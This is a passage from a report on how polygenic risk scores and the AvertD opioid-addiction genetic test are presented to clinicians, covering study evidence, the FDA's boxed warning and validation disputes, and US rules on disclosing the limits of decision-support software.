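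The 5% is invented, but the result doesn't depend on it. If the unlabelled men's risk is r, the labelled group's share of cases is (100 × 4r) ÷ (100 × 4r + 900r), which is 400 ÷ 1,300, or about 31%. Hingorani gives a lower detection rate of 26%. Putting eMERGE's odds ratios into the same formula gives about 29% for European men and 25% for African American men. On any of these figures, about 70% to 75% of future cases occur in men without the label.

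The diabetes cut-off is stricter and misses an even larger share of cases. It labels only 2% of people, also at four times the risk of the rest, and Hingorani calculates that 94% of cases occur outside this group. A looser cut-off would find more cases, but it would also lower the average risk of the people labelled, because risk rises smoothly with the score.

How much this matters depends on how doctors treat the men who are not labelled high risk. Hingorani judges the score as a screening test, and by that standard it performs badly. But eMERGE's designers meant the report to supplement usual care, and a man with an unremarkable polygenic score can still get a high-risk result because of a mutation or his family history. If doctors treat the unlabelled men as they would have without the report, it does those men no harm. It could do them considerable harm if a doctor takes "not high risk"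 as a reason to ignore a symptom or skip a screening discussion, which would be an omission error.

The network tried to prevent this by avoiding the words "low risk" in all its communications. Mayo Clinic's *Polygenic Risk Scores* also warns that people without a high score may still be at risk, or may already have the disease. These precautions are sensible but rely on a busy doctor noticing the difference between "not high" and "low".

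### The case for a simple category

The designers chose a two-category label mainly because potential participants said in interviews that it was much easier to understand than a quantitative risk. The designers also thought it would make clearer who needed to act.

Giving numbers was also difficult in practice. Calculating an absolute risk for a patient's age requires data on when people develop the disease, and Lennon and colleagues report that many important conditions lack such data. They accept that an age-based absolute risk would be more useful in the clinic.

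The argument that an easier format helps people understand their risk is about patients. It is weaker for doctors, who routinely use absolute risks, and Linder and colleagues give this as their reason for printing those figures for breast cancer and coronary disease. An easier format also doesn't guarantee that people will understand the result. In *Attitudes among Parents towards Return of Disease-Related Polygenic Risk Scores*, researchers showed 40 African American and Hispanic parents a mock report that put their child at high risk of asthma or type 2 diabetes. The parents valued the information, but the researchers found important gaps in understanding, which depended partly on how the report framed the risk.

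### How firm would a number be?

A better argument for the category is that absolute risks can be surprisingly sensitive to how researchers calculate them. *Analytic Choices Shape Genomic Risk Estimates from Electronic Health Records* (Chen, Knerr and colleagues, 2026) showed this for coronary disease among 11,699 adults in eMERGE.

They first changed the definition of a case. A search of medical records for heart attacks and procedures to reopen or bypass arteries found 455 people with the disease, while 500 people reported having it in a survey. Of the people who had both kinds of data and were identified by at least one source, only 37% were identified by both. People in the top 5% of polygenic scores had 2.05 times the risk of the rest under the record-based definition and 1.49 times under the self-reported one. The margins of error overlap, but the first estimate is in line with eMERGE's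 aim of a roughly twofold difference, while the second falls well short. When reviewers checked 15 disputed cases by hand, the record search was right in 11, so the higher estimate is probably more accurate.

The researchers then changed the age at which they began counting each person as under observation. A hospital may have no record of what happened to a patient before a first visit at 45, and treating that patient as observed and healthy since birth makes the disease look rarer than it is. The estimated risk of coronary disease by age 75 was 14.9% when counting from birth, 18.8% from the first entry in the records, and 22.5% from the start of the latest unbroken run of entries. The hazard ratio, which compares how fast people with and without high scores develop the disease, ranged only from 2.13 to 2.24.

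A rough calculation shows how this could change a patient's report. With a hazard ratio of 2.2, the risk by age 75 for someone with a high score is about 1 − (1 − background risk)^2.2. A background risk of 18.8% gives 37%, and one of 22.5% gives 43%. Both background risks come from the same patients' records. The category is "high risk" either way, which hides the uncertainty from the doctor without removing it.

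### What doctors did with the reports

*Return of genome-informed risk-assessment results for common conditions* (2026) describes how eMERGE reports were delivered to 23,840 people. Nearly 35% had a high-risk result for at least one condition. The designers had expected about 25%, but they based that estimate mainly on DNA results, and family history was one of the two most common reasons for a high-risk result. Doctors may take a high-risk label somewhat less seriously when it appears on a third of all reports, even though each condition's cut-off is strict.

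Staff tried to explain results individually to 4,911 people and did so for 78.5% of the adults and 67.5% of the children. These figures describe the delivery of results to patients and families, so they are not evidence about clinicians' decisions.

Clinicians' actions are part of the trial's main outcome, which counts new appointments, orders and referrals related to the condition within six months of the result. The designers assumed that 20% of high-risk participants would take up the recommendations, compared with 10% of the others. CenterWatch's *The Electronic Medical Records and GEnomics (eMERGE) Network Genomic Risk Assessment* lists a single treatment group and an estimated completion date of 31 December 2026. Because the trial has no randomised group that goes without reports, researchers have to compare high-risk participants with the rest, who may differ in other ways that affect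 testing. They plan to partly address this with a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above a cut-off with those just below it.

Finding out what doctors did is difficult even with full access to the records. *Current Limitations of Electronic Health Record Systems in Supporting Pragmatic Clinical Trials* (Wagholikar, Pacheco and colleagues, 2025) reports that 54 of the 98 outcomes eMERGE wanted to measure would be hard to extract. Doctors' orders are often recorded as free text or local codes, and get a standard code only after the test or procedure has taken place. If a patient never turns up for a scan, a search of the standard codes will miss the doctor's order.

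A rise in testing would also not show whether doctors relied on the scores appropriately. The trial counts recommended actions, so a test that a doctor orders because of a poorly validated score counts the same as one ordered because of a well-validated score. To distinguish them, researchers would need to check each action against the quality of the evidence for that patient.

Doctors may also pay the reports little attention. In an earlier phase of eMERGE, a New York hospital added single-gene results to patients' electronic records as PDF files. *An electronic health record (EHR) log analysis shows limited clinician engagement* reports that clinicians made little use of such unsolicited results. This evidence is about clinicians, but not about polygenic scores. Doctors who never open a report can't over-rely on it, but they also miss any warning it contains.

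### ProGRESS: a percentage, a picture and a red label

ProGRESS has an easier task because it deals only with prostate cancer. It aims to enrol 5,000 men aged 55 to 69, and randomly assigns them to receive either standard information about screening or recommendations based on their genetic risk. Screening with a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) can reduce deaths from the disease, but it also finds cancers that would never have caused trouble, and guidelines disagree about who should have it. A man's absolute risk is therefore directly relevant to his decision.

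*Development and pilot testing of a prostate cancer polygenic risk report* (Griffin, Danowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the summary that patients and their primary care clinicians receive. The overall result and the recommendation come first, in bold. Below them is a pictograph array, a set of small figures in which the coloured share represents men who develop prostate cancer. It lets the reader compare men in the patient's risk category with men in general. In the tested example, the lifetime risk is 37%. The pictograph also shows the 63 in every 100 men who do not develop the disease, which a phrase like "twice the risk" leaves out.

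The estimate comes from a model that combines the polygenic score with family history and genetic ancestry. The summary lists next steps, a second page answers common questions, and technical laboratory reports follow. The example report also shows "high risk" in red, so ProGRESS still uses a category, with a number to explain it.

Before trial participants received their results, the researchers showed the summary and the question page to eight other men in late 2024. Most found that the pictograph helped them understand the risk. The bell curve and the graph of risk by age on the second page fared much worse. One man who considered himself fairly smart did not know what "cumulative incidence" meant. Griffin and colleagues cite similar results from a study of glaucoma reports, in which participants preferred pictographs and pie charts and thought that bell curves exaggerated the risk.

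The men understood the 37% but disagreed about whether it was high. One called it "scary high", while another did not think it seemed like a high risk. The red label was less ambiguous, and most of the men noticed the colour immediately. Colour is therefore useful when the estimate is sound, but it would draw just as much attention to a badly calibrated one.

Eight interviews are too few to measure how often people misunderstand a page, though they can reveal its confusing features. All eight men had already taken part in interviews about polygenic scores, so they probably knew more than most patients. The researchers did not compare the report with another version or interview any clinicians for this pilot.

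### What patients and clinicians made of percentiles

The earlier interviews did include clinicians. Clayman, Cheam and colleagues (2026), in *Patient and primary care clinician perspectives on polygenic risk scores*, interviewed 42 male patients, 21 primary care providers (doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants) and 7 nurses in the US veterans' health system. They used mock reports instead of the ProGRESS report. The mock reports placed a man at the 90th, 60th or 10th percentile of polygenic risk for prostate cancer, without accounting for his age or family history.

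Many patients misread the percentiles. Some thought that any percentile above zero meant raised risk, although a man at the 10th percentile has an inherited risk well below average. Others thought the score measured their overall risk of prostate cancer, or that they could lower it by changing their habits. One asked whether he could repeat the test in six months to see if his score had changed, although a person's inherited DNA stays the same.

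The clinicians' answers bear more directly on over-reliance. Many said they would use the score to decide how often to test a man's PSA. One nurse suggested every two years for men at the lower end and every six months or less for men at high risk. A doctor was willing to order the test more or less readily depending on the score, even if that meant "going against the Task Force recommendations", the national guidelines on screening. These clinicians were responding to a percentile alone, without an absolute risk or evidence that changing the interval would help the patient.

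Others did the opposite. One doctor did not know enough about the scores to give them much weight, and another ordered PSA tests with all routine blood work and would continue to do so. It is hard to say whether these clinicians relied on the score too little, because the right response to it is unsettled.

Both groups found it easier to act on a high result than on a low one. Patients generally expected a high score to lead to earlier or more frequent screening, but none said a low score would make him stop screening altogether. Clayman and colleagues warn that polygenic scores could therefore increase over-screening, because high results would add more tests than low results would remove. The patients' reluctance to stop screening somewhat eases the concern about false reassurance, at least for prostate cancer, where testing is already a habit.

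The interviews are better evidence of patients' understanding than of clinicians'. The researchers asked patients to think aloud as they read the reports, which exposed mistakes. They asked clinicians whether they had questions or trouble with the material, so a clinician who had confidently misread a percentile would have had no reason to speak up. Both groups were also predicting how they would respond to a hypothetical result.

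### When a report gives every kind of number

In a Swedish study, *A mixed-methods exploration of stakeholder experiences and perspectives*, Flores, Harkin and colleagues (2026) surveyed women aged 30 to 49 about how they responded to polygenic breast cancer results received by email. The reports combined almost every format: the score in standard deviations and as a percentile, the ten-year absolute risk, the risk relative to the average, and charts comparing the woman with the population.

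About 75% of the women in the first survey, four to six weeks after the result, agreed that the explanations were understandable, compared with about 82% in the second survey, nine months after the result. The increase does not show that understanding improved, because the two surveys had different respondents and the researchers could not match individual answers. The women were also rating their own understanding, and nobody tested whether they had read the figures correctly.

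Their written comments were less positive. Women, including some who worked in health care or had medical degrees, described the results as hard to interpret and very academic. Half of the written responses included requests for improvements such as simpler language, clearer pictures or an explicit risk category. Some women who had been shown their absolute risk still wanted help deciding whether it was high.

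A category based on relative risk can also mislead. The Swedish study classed a woman's risk as "slightly elevated" if it was at least 1.5 times the average. In one example from the report, a ten-year risk of 1.19% is 1.05 times the average, so the average is about 1.13%. A woman of the same age could therefore be classed as "slightly elevated" with a ten-year risk of only 1.7%. Putting the percentage beside the category would let her doctor see that her risk is only about 0.6 percentage points above average.

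Flores and colleagues also surveyed six professionals, including an oncologist, a geneticist and a breast radiologist. Five were neutral or undecided about the accuracy of polygenic scores, and the sixth rated them moderately accurate. In a group discussion, the radiologist cited an AUC of about 0.6 and the likelihood of putting women in the wrong risk category. The researchers asked for views on the scores in general and did not test how well the six could interpret a patient's report.

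## AvertD: a boxed warning on a genetic test for opioid addiction risk

AvertD is a genetic test that doctors in the United States can order before prescribing opioid painkillers to a patient for the first time. A laboratory reads 15 common variants in the patient's DNA. An algorithm then classifies the patient as having "Elevated Genetic Risk" or "Non-Elevated Genetic Risk" of opioid use disorder, a pattern of opioid use that causes significant impairment or distress. AvertD is a commercial product, whereas patients receive the eMERGE and ProGRESS reports through research studies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in December 2023, although an advisory panel had voted heavily against an earlier version. The FDA relied mainly on a narrow indication, a boxed warning and compulsory training to keep doctors from trusting the result too much.

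The test is also designed differently from the scores described so far. The 15 variants appear to come from candidate-gene studies, in which researchers pick genes that seem biologically relevant instead of searching the whole genome. The company developed the algorithm with machine learning and treats it as proprietary, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is a plain weighted sum.

### From refusal to approval

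According to an FDA briefing document (2022), in August 2021 the agency turned down SOLVD Health's request to sell AvertD, and it upheld that decision on appeal in January 2022. The company applied again that June with more information about the people in its clinical study. At this stage, the test report gave a patient's genetic risk as "YES" or "NO", or "N/A" if the test had failed.

In October 2022, the FDA asked a panel of outside experts whether the test's probable benefits outweighed its probable risks. Two voted yes and 11 voted no (FDA, *Chemistry and Toxicology Devices Panel*, meeting transcript, 2022). Two of the 11, the anaesthesiologist Timothy Ness and the ethicist Colleen Gallagher, objected mainly to the test reporting results only as high or low. Ness said he would have voted yes if it had reported continuous data.

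The other nine raised problems that a new format could not solve. Laura Bierut, a psychiatrist who works on genetics, doubted that the 15 variants could distinguish people with the disorder from people without it. Brian Bateman, an anaesthesiologist, wanted to know why the variants seemed to predict better than genome-wide studies. He and the addiction specialist Adam Gordon also pointed out that nobody had studied how the test would change prescribing. Wilson Compton, one of the two in favour, said he had narrowly decided on yes because he thought the test would probably add something to the questionnaires doctors already use.

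SOLVD's subsidiary AutoGenomics then submitted a modified test. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2023) lists changes including a numerical score, a narrower indication, a boxed warning, fact sheets, mandatory training and a post-approval study. The evidence of accuracy still came from the clinical study that the panel had reviewed. The FDA did not consult the panel again, saying that the new application contained substantially similar information.

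### The narrow indication, and the parents who wanted children tested

Doctors may use AvertD only for adults who are about to receive a first prescription of oral opioids, lasting 4 to 30 days, for acute pain, such as pain after planned surgery. The patient must consent. The company originally proposed allowing the test before an adult's first prescription for acute pain, however long the prescription lasted. The final wording is fairly precise and matches the kind of opioid use the company set out to study.

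Yet people were already asking for wider use at the panel's public hearing. The FDA noted that most of the patients who spoke there expected doctors to test children, despite the minimum age of 18. The transcript shows that many of these speakers were bereaved parents or professionals. Ken Daniels, whose son died of an overdose at 23, said he would want his child tested if he were a young parent. Guillermo Chacon, an oral surgeon, described patients in their early teens having wisdom teeth removed and called a test of this kind an invaluable tool. Another surgeon, Kamran Hamid, wanted a test with "a simple answer". The psychiatrist Walter Dunn voted no partly because he took such comments as a sign that doctors would rely on AvertD too much.

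The company's study enrolled nobody under 18. The FDA kept the age limit in the indication and required a further warning about age in the label, but not in the boxed warning. The laboratory could easily enforce the limit by checking each patient's date of birth and rejecting samples from anyone under 18, but the conditions of approval don't require this.

### The boxed warning, line by line

A boxed warning is the most prominent kind of warning on an American medical label. AvertD's has six lines, which the table paraphrases.

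| Warning | Misuse it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Use opioid-sparing techniques for every patient, whatever the result | Prescribing freely after a non-elevated result | What the result should change |
| Do not use the test in patients receiving treatment for chronic pain | Testing people outside the intended population | Whether the test works within that population |
| An elevated result does not mean that the patient will develop the disorder, or does not already have it; the test is not for diagnosis | Treating the result as a diagnosis | How likely the disorder is |
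| A non-elevated result does not mean that the patient will not develop the disorder | False reassurance | How much risk remains |
| Do not base any treatment decision on the result alone | Replacing a full assessment with the test | How much weight the result deserves |
| Testing is voluntary and must not be part of a mandatory programme | Compulsory testing | How free the choice is once testing becomes routine |

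The advice on opioid-sparing techniques is the most useful line because it tells the doctor what to do, but it also makes the test less necessary. Andrew Kolodny, president of Physicians for Responsible Opioid Prescribing, told the panel that preventing addiction requires more cautious prescribing, not a genetic test. Public Citizen's *Letter to the FDA Opposing Marketing Authorization of AvertD* goes further, calling it dangerous to assume that doctors can readily identify a high-risk subset of patients. If doctors are cautious with everyone, an elevated result can still lead them to shorten a prescription or monitor the patient more closely, but it will change the patient's care less.

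Clinicians can easily obey the ban on using the result alone and still rely on it too heavily. A surgeon could meet the label's requirement to consider other information by asking about family history, find nothing worrying, and still withhold opioids because of the test.

### The score, the fact sheets and the training

The test report now gives a number as well as a category, and a score of 0.33 or more counts as elevated. The earlier version's software already calculated a score between 0 and 1 and used the same cut-off, so the main change is that doctors can see the number. This is an improvement because they can now tell a patient at 0.34 from one at 0.95.

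However, the score is not an absolute risk. A doctor could easily read 0.40 as a 40% chance of addiction, but the FDA's summary contains no evidence that the scores match actual rates of addiction. The label includes a table showing the risk for each category of result at two assumed levels of background risk, which is more useful to a prescriber than the score.

AutoGenomics must also train health care providers before they prescribe the test. The training has to cover which patients the test is suitable for, what the results mean, the clinical study and the test's limitations. Providers receive a fact sheet during the training. They must agree to obtain each patient's consent and provide a separate patient fact sheet before taking a sample. Patients also get a document of frequently asked questions.

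Compulsory training is a stronger safeguard than a label because doctors cannot skip it if the company enforces the rule. But the conditions listed in the FDA's summary do not include an exam, so a doctor could attend without understanding the material. The company that profits from the test is also responsible for teaching doctors about its weaknesses.

### Who was in the validation study

The company's study took place at ten American sites in 2019 and early 2020. Clinicians assessed whether each participant had opioid use disorder and took a cheek swab, and a laboratory ran the test without knowing the diagnoses. A statistician selected 385 of the 812 participants, balancing the groups by age, sex and time since first exposure to opioids. The test gave valid results for 381 people:

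- Of 174 people with the disorder, 144 had an elevated result, a sensitivity of 82.8%.
- Of 207 people without it, 164 had a non-elevated result, a specificity of 79.2%.

The study asked participants when they had first taken prescription opioids, rather than following them from a first prescription. That first use was on average ten years earlier, and in one case 51 years earlier. Participants could misremember it, though their inherited DNA would not have changed. SOLVD's chief executive, Keri Donaldson, told the panel that the company had validated that every patient took oral opioids for between 4 and 30 days. The FDA's later summary shows that only about 35% of participants had a documented prescription from around the date they gave.

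A more serious problem is that 133 of the 174 people with the disorder (76%) came from two opioid treatment programmes, and nearly 95% of these 133 had it in severe form. Most of the comparison group had no history of any substance use disorder. The study therefore largely compared people at opposite extremes, whereas a surgeon's patients include many in between.

Sensitivity was 70.7% at the other eight sites, compared with 86.5% at the treatment programmes. The FDA's summary gives a p-value of 1.00 for this difference, which would mean the data show no sign of a real one. That figure cannot be right and may be a copying error, since it also appears with another comparison in the summary. Standard tests on the published counts give a p-value between about 0.02 and 0.04, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The 70.7% is uncertain because it comes from only 41 people, 29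 of whom attended a research clinic with a prescriber authorised to treat opioid dependence.

Cases and controls also tended to come from different places. All 86 participants from a Nevada hospital had the disorder, while none of the 77 from a Tennessee practice did. Any genetic difference between the local populations could look like a difference in addiction risk.

### What an elevated result means for a patient

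Almost half the people in the study had the disorder, but a surgeon's patients would have a far lower risk. The FDA's summary uses a background risk of 5% as an example, and the label also covers 1%. Taking the study's sensitivity and specificity at face value, the results for 10,000 patients would be:

| | 5% background risk | 1% background risk |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who will develop the disorder | 500 | 100 |
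| Of these, elevated result | 414 | 83 |
| Patients who will not develop it | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| Of these, elevated result | 1,973 | 2,057 |
| Risk after an elevated result | 17.3% | 3.9% |
| Risk after a non-elevated result | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Ratio of the two risks | 15.3 | 17.6 |
| Ratio of the two odds | 18.3 | 18.3 |

At a background risk of 5%, about 17% of patients with an elevated result (414 of 2,387) will develop opioid use disorder, compared with about 1% of those with a non-elevated result.

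The FDA's summary describes the same example differently. For two patients with a background risk of 5%, it gives the probability of developing the disorder as 18 times higher after an elevated result than after a non-elevated one. But 18 is the ratio of the odds. The odds are 414 to 1,973 (0.21) after an elevated result and 86 to 7,527 (0.011) after a non-elevated one, and dividing the unrounded odds gives about 18. The ratio of the probabilities, 17.3% and 1.1%, is about 15. At the panel meeting, Donaldson had correctly called a figure of 18.1 a diagnostic odds ratio.

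The summary also describes an elevated result as 18 times more likely in a patient who will develop the disorder than in one who will not. The correct figure is about 4, since 82.8% of the first group and 20.8% of the second have elevated results.

A prescriber who hears "18 times" could easily conclude that opioids are too dangerous for the patient, but might react differently on learning that 83 of every 100 patients with an elevated result will not develop the disorder. If the background risk falls to 1%, that number rises to 96. The ratio of risks also rises, from 15 to almost 18, so the relative figure becomes more alarming even though the patient's actual risk drops from 17% to 4%.

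A non-elevated result can mislead in the opposite direction. It would be true to tell a doctor that 99% of patients with this result will stay free of the disorder, but at a background risk of 5%, so would 95% of all patients, or of those cleared by a coin toss. At the panel meeting, the company's statistician reported that at least 97.6% of reassuring results would be correct at background risks up to 10%. That figure is high mainly because most patients never develop the disorder.

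These calculations use the sensitivity that depends heavily on patients from treatment programmes. With the results from the other eight sites and a background risk of 5%, the risk would be about 15% after an elevated result and 1.9% after a non-elevated one, and the ratio between them would fall to 8.

### The critics' case

In April 2024, 31 experts wrote to the FDA asking it to withdraw its approval of AvertD. They argued that the test uses an approach "abandoned by mainstream genetics" (Eglovitch, 2024, *FDA criticized for approval of genetic test for opioid addiction risk*). They wrote that even about six million markers across the genome cannot predict opioid addiction well enough to be useful to doctors. They also cited evidence that the test's 15 variants predict it no better than chance after proper adjustment for ancestry. In a second letter, they asked the agency that runs Medicare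 and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, not to pay for the test.

AvertD's reported accuracy looks surprisingly high compared with ordinary polygenic scores. In the typical heart disease score discussed earlier, future patients score on average 0.48 standard deviations above everyone else. At AvertD's false-alarm rate of 20.8%, such a score would detect about 37% of future cases. AvertD uses only 15 variants, but to detect 83% of cases it would need a gap of about 1.8 standard deviations, almost four times as wide.

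The company replied that a blinded study at several sites had validated the test, and that it was conducting further studies in routine care. Blinding is a strength because it prevented the laboratory from adjusting results to fit the diagnoses, but it doesn't correct for how the study selected its participants. The FDA declined to comment on the letters but repeated that it had found reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, given all the evidence and the urgent need for such devices (Ovalle, 2024, *Scientists urge FDA to rescind approval of test for opioid addiction risk*).

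In January 2025, Davis, Jinwala and colleagues published a much larger test of the variants, *Utility of Candidate Genes From an Algorithm Designed to Predict Genetic Risk*. They studied 452,664 American veterans who had filled an opioid prescription, 33,669 of whom had a recorded diagnosis of opioid use disorder. Together, the 15 variants explained 0.40% of the variation in who had the disorder. The researchers also trained machine learning models on part of the data and tested them on the rest, with equal numbers of people with and without the disorder. The model using the variants was right 52.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 59.5% for a model using only age and sex.

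The study also showed how ancestry can make useless variants look predictive. If a variant is more common in one population, and people with the disorder in a dataset come disproportionately from that population, the variant will be associated with the disorder even if it has no effect on addiction. Before adjustment for ancestry, 13 of the 15 variants were associated with the disorder in the veterans. After adjustment, only three were, and five of the ten that were no longer associated had reversed direction. Separately, the variants distinguished people of European and African ancestry with 90% accuracy.

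However, broad differences in ancestry probably do not explain most of AvertD's results. About 92% of the participants in the company's study were white, and the test performed about as well among them as in the whole group. Finer genetic differences between the sites, the extreme cases, and the way the statistician selected participants remain possible explanations, but none has been shown to account for the gap between the two studies.

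Because AvertD's algorithm is proprietary, Davis and colleagues could test only its variants in the veterans study, using their own models. The company's algorithm might combine the variants better, but it is still limited by the information they contain. The participants were also mostly men and older than the general population. Davis and colleagues did address several objections that the company had raised at the panel meeting against an earlier critical study. Results were similar among 125,514 veterans whose recorded opioid use totalled only 4 to 30 days, and a stricter definition of the disorder made little difference.

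The company had offered the panel different evidence on ancestry, a simulation of more than a million people from each of several populations. It reported that a person's population could not be identified from their AvertD result. This addresses whether the test labels some groups as high-risk more often than others, but not whether the labels are right, because simulated people have no real addiction outcomes to check them against.

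### Whether a warning can make up for weak validity

The FDA based its case for approval partly on the safeguards. In its announcement, the agency acknowledged that false results could lead to needless opioid prescriptions or untreated pain, and argued that labelling and training could reduce these risks "in part" (FDA, 2023). In its summary, it went further and called such measures likely to be effective in addressing uncertainty about the test, although doctors can only learn of that uncertainty from a label, and reducing it requires better data.

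If the company's figures are right, the difference between 17% and 1% is large enough to inform a decision about pain relief, and the main danger is that a doctor will treat 17% as a certainty or 1% as zero. The warning's statements about elevated and non-elevated results address those mistakes.

If the veterans study is closer to the truth, the warning is not enough. With a background risk of 5% and a test as accurate as the study's model, a patient's risk would be 5.6% after an elevated result and 4.5% after a non-elevated one. The appropriate response to such a result would be to ignore it, but the warning does not include that advice. Its six lines would suit an excellent test equally well, since even an excellent test is sometimes wrong and should not replace a full assessment. A doctor who followed all six could still give a patient weaker pain relief because of a nearly meaningless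 result.

A more informative warning would mention that most people with the disorder in the validation study came from addiction treatment programmes, and that independent researchers have found little predictive value in the variants. But a regulator that put that last finding on the label would struggle to defend approving the test.

### Blood samples and the post-approval study

In April 2026, SOLVD Health announced that the FDA had approved AvertD for use with blood samples as well as cheek swabs, and that the test was now broadly available. Hospitals often take blood before surgery anyway, so a doctor can add AvertD with little extra effort. The new sampling method does not settle the dispute about the variants.

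The announcement repeats the main limits on use, including the age limit and the exclusion of chronic pain. But it describes the results only as two categories and omits the numerical score that the company had added after the panel's criticism. It also promotes the test to hospitals and insurers as a way to strengthen the "defensibility" of prescribing decisions. This could encourage over-reliance, because a doctor who orders a test partly for legal protection has a reason to follow the result. The company also suggests that insurers could build the test into their payment rules, which could make a formally voluntary test hard for patients to refuse.

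The FDA's remaining safeguard is a study of at least 3,000 patients, who must undergo yearly assessments for five years or until at least 50 people in each relevant demographic group have developed the disorder. The study must measure the test's accuracy, how results change prescribing, and whether doctors understand whom the test is for, what a result means and what to do with it. This is an unusually direct check on whether a label works, but it comes after doctors have started using the test.

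The study was enrolling in early 2026. Its registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AvertD Post-Approval Study*, gives a target of 4,000 patients and lists one location. Patients who join in 2026 will complete five years of follow-up in 2031. If 1% of the 4,000 develop the disorder, the study will have only about 40 cases across all demographic groups, and its estimate of overall sensitivity could be off by about 12 percentage points in either direction. If 5% develop it, the study will have about 200 cases.

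The design will also make the study's results hard to interpret. Every participant must have a prescription for AvertD, so researchers can't compare how doctors prescribe with and without the test. The test results may also change the outcomes they are meant to predict. If a doctor withholds opioids after an elevated result and the patient never becomes addicted, the result will count as a false positive, even if the test was right and the doctor's decision prevented the addiction.

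## Legal rules and professional advice on stating a tool's limits

The FDA could insist on a boxed warning for AvertD because the company needed the agency's approval to sell the test. Other polygenic tools may come with far fewer stated limits, depending on whether the developer supplies software, a laboratory result or part of a hospital's record system. On 28 December 2026, the United States will stop requiring health record software to disclose the limits of its predictive tools. The European Union will require similar disclosures for AI in medical devices, but only from August 2028.

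### When decision-support software is a medical device

American law treats software for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease as a medical device unless it qualifies for an exemption. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets them:

1. The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from equipment that records signals.
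2. It works with medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions without replacing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion makes over-reliance a legal question. Under this criterion, the FDA warns that automation bias can lead to errors of both commission and omission. It argues that the bias increases when a decision is urgent, because the user has too little time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore cannot meet the criterion.

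A GP could spend a month on a polygenic score and still be unable to check it, so Lyell and Coiera's point about the effort of verifying advice is more relevant here than the FDA's emphasis on time.

The FDA has also become more relaxed about software that gives a single answer. In its 2022 guidance, it reasoned that users are more likely to accept a single output uncritically than to accept one option from a list. It also treated software that gave a risk score for a specific disease as a device. The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued the current, slightly corrected version on 29 January. It now tolerates a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, and it accepts some risk scores. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary from the law firm Cooley, calls the change on single recommendations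 a significant departure.

Cooley also criticises the FDA for citing only one engineering paper, from 2004, to support its concern about automation bias. That is weak support, but there is better evidence for the concern, including the review by Lyell and Coiera.

### Why genetic data changes the answer

Software that calculates a polygenic score from a patient's DNA data will probably fail the first criterion, even if it explains its results well. The FDA counts genetic sequences as "patterns", including variant call format files, which list where a person's DNA differs from a reference sequence. The agency's examples of devices include a program that reads such a file and recommends approved treatments.

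The FDA gives two examples of programs that predict cardiovascular events. The first uses a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test for heart strain, and the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it. The second also uses genetic variants without "established relevance" to its recommendation, and the FDA intends to regulate it. Even if the variants in a well-studied heart disease score have established relevance, a program that reads them from a variant file still analyses a pattern and so fails the first criterion.

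Software that starts from a finished genetic result can be exempt from regulation. The FDA's examples of exempt software include a program that uses a woman's BRCA1 status, family history and earlier mammograms to suggest that her doctor consider more frequent screening. The guidance has no example of a program that starts from a polygenic percentile. Like BRCA1 status, a percentile is a single result, but the FDA expects accepted sources to support the relevance of the information a program uses. Such support would be hard to show for many scores, particularly in patients whose ancestry was barely covered by the studies behind the score.

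The first criterion therefore depends on the kind of data and has little to do with how easily a doctor can check the result. A 15-variant score could still count as a device even if its developer published every variant and weight, with a worked example for every patient.

If the software is a medical device, its maker may need FDA review before selling it. FDA labelling rules for diagnostic tests also require a statement of intended use, limitations and performance, but they do not automatically require a warning as prominent as AvertD's boxed warning.

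### What the FDA wants doctors to know

For software that seeks the exemption, the FDA recommends disclosing:

- the intended use, users and patients
- the information the software needs, how to obtain it and how good it has to be
- how the developers built and validated the algorithm, in plain language
- which patients the data came from, so that doctors can compare them with their own
- the results of validation studies, including any groups in whom performance is untested or highly variable
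- anything relevant that is known or unknown about the individual patient, such as a missing test result

A polygenic device would not qualify for the exemption, so these recommendations do not apply to it directly, but they are still a good template for its label. The recommendation about untested groups is especially useful because it helps a doctor see where the tool may fail, and AvertD's boxed warning includes nothing about such groups.

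One of the FDA's examples shows how much detail it expects. A program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The label identifies the intended users and patients. The FDA still considers the program a device because doctors can't tell which information it takes from the medical record or which variables most influenced its advice. They also can't tell whether the developers validated it on independent data, or how the cases varied by breast density and ethnicity. Without those details, a doctor can't judge whether the advice applies to the patient, even though the training set was large.

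XPRS would do well on one of these points because it shows which genes contributed most to a score. Its breakdown does not include information about the cohorts behind the score, so it would do badly on the other points unless its developers added that.

The FDA also recognises that a label can be too long to be useful. It advises developers to put the information that matters most to the decision first and to provide further detail separately. It adds that some developers may need to run usability tests, which could show whether clinicians understand the tool's limits. However, the guidance is not binding, and developers can satisfy the law in other ways.

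### Tests that a laboratory runs itself

A company can avoid much of this by selling a result instead of software. A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs and performs, and many American genetic tests reach doctors this way. In May 2024, the FDA issued a rule that would have phased in its device requirements for these tests over four years. Laboratory associations sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule, holding that Congress had not given the FDA authority to regulate these tests as devices. The agency did not appeal, and in September 2025 it restored the earlier wording of its regulations.

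Laboratories still need certification under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, a 1988 law. Its rules mainly concern whether a laboratory measures accurately and reliably, and do not require proof that the result predicts disease. Laboratories must give clients information that may affect how they interpret a result, but only on request.

This division suits a potassium test better than a polygenic score. If a laboratory measures potassium correctly, doctors already know what the number means. With a polygenic score, the laboratory work is the easy part, as it was for eMERGE. A laboratory could correctly report that a patient is in the 97th percentile without any FDA-reviewed statement about which patients the score works for.

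The Texas ruling concerned tests that laboratories perform as a service. The FDA's guidance still applies to software that a company distributes for hospitals to run on their own patients' data. A laboratory that sends doctors a report along with interactive software for exploring it would be harder to classify.

### HTI-1 and its list of 31 facts

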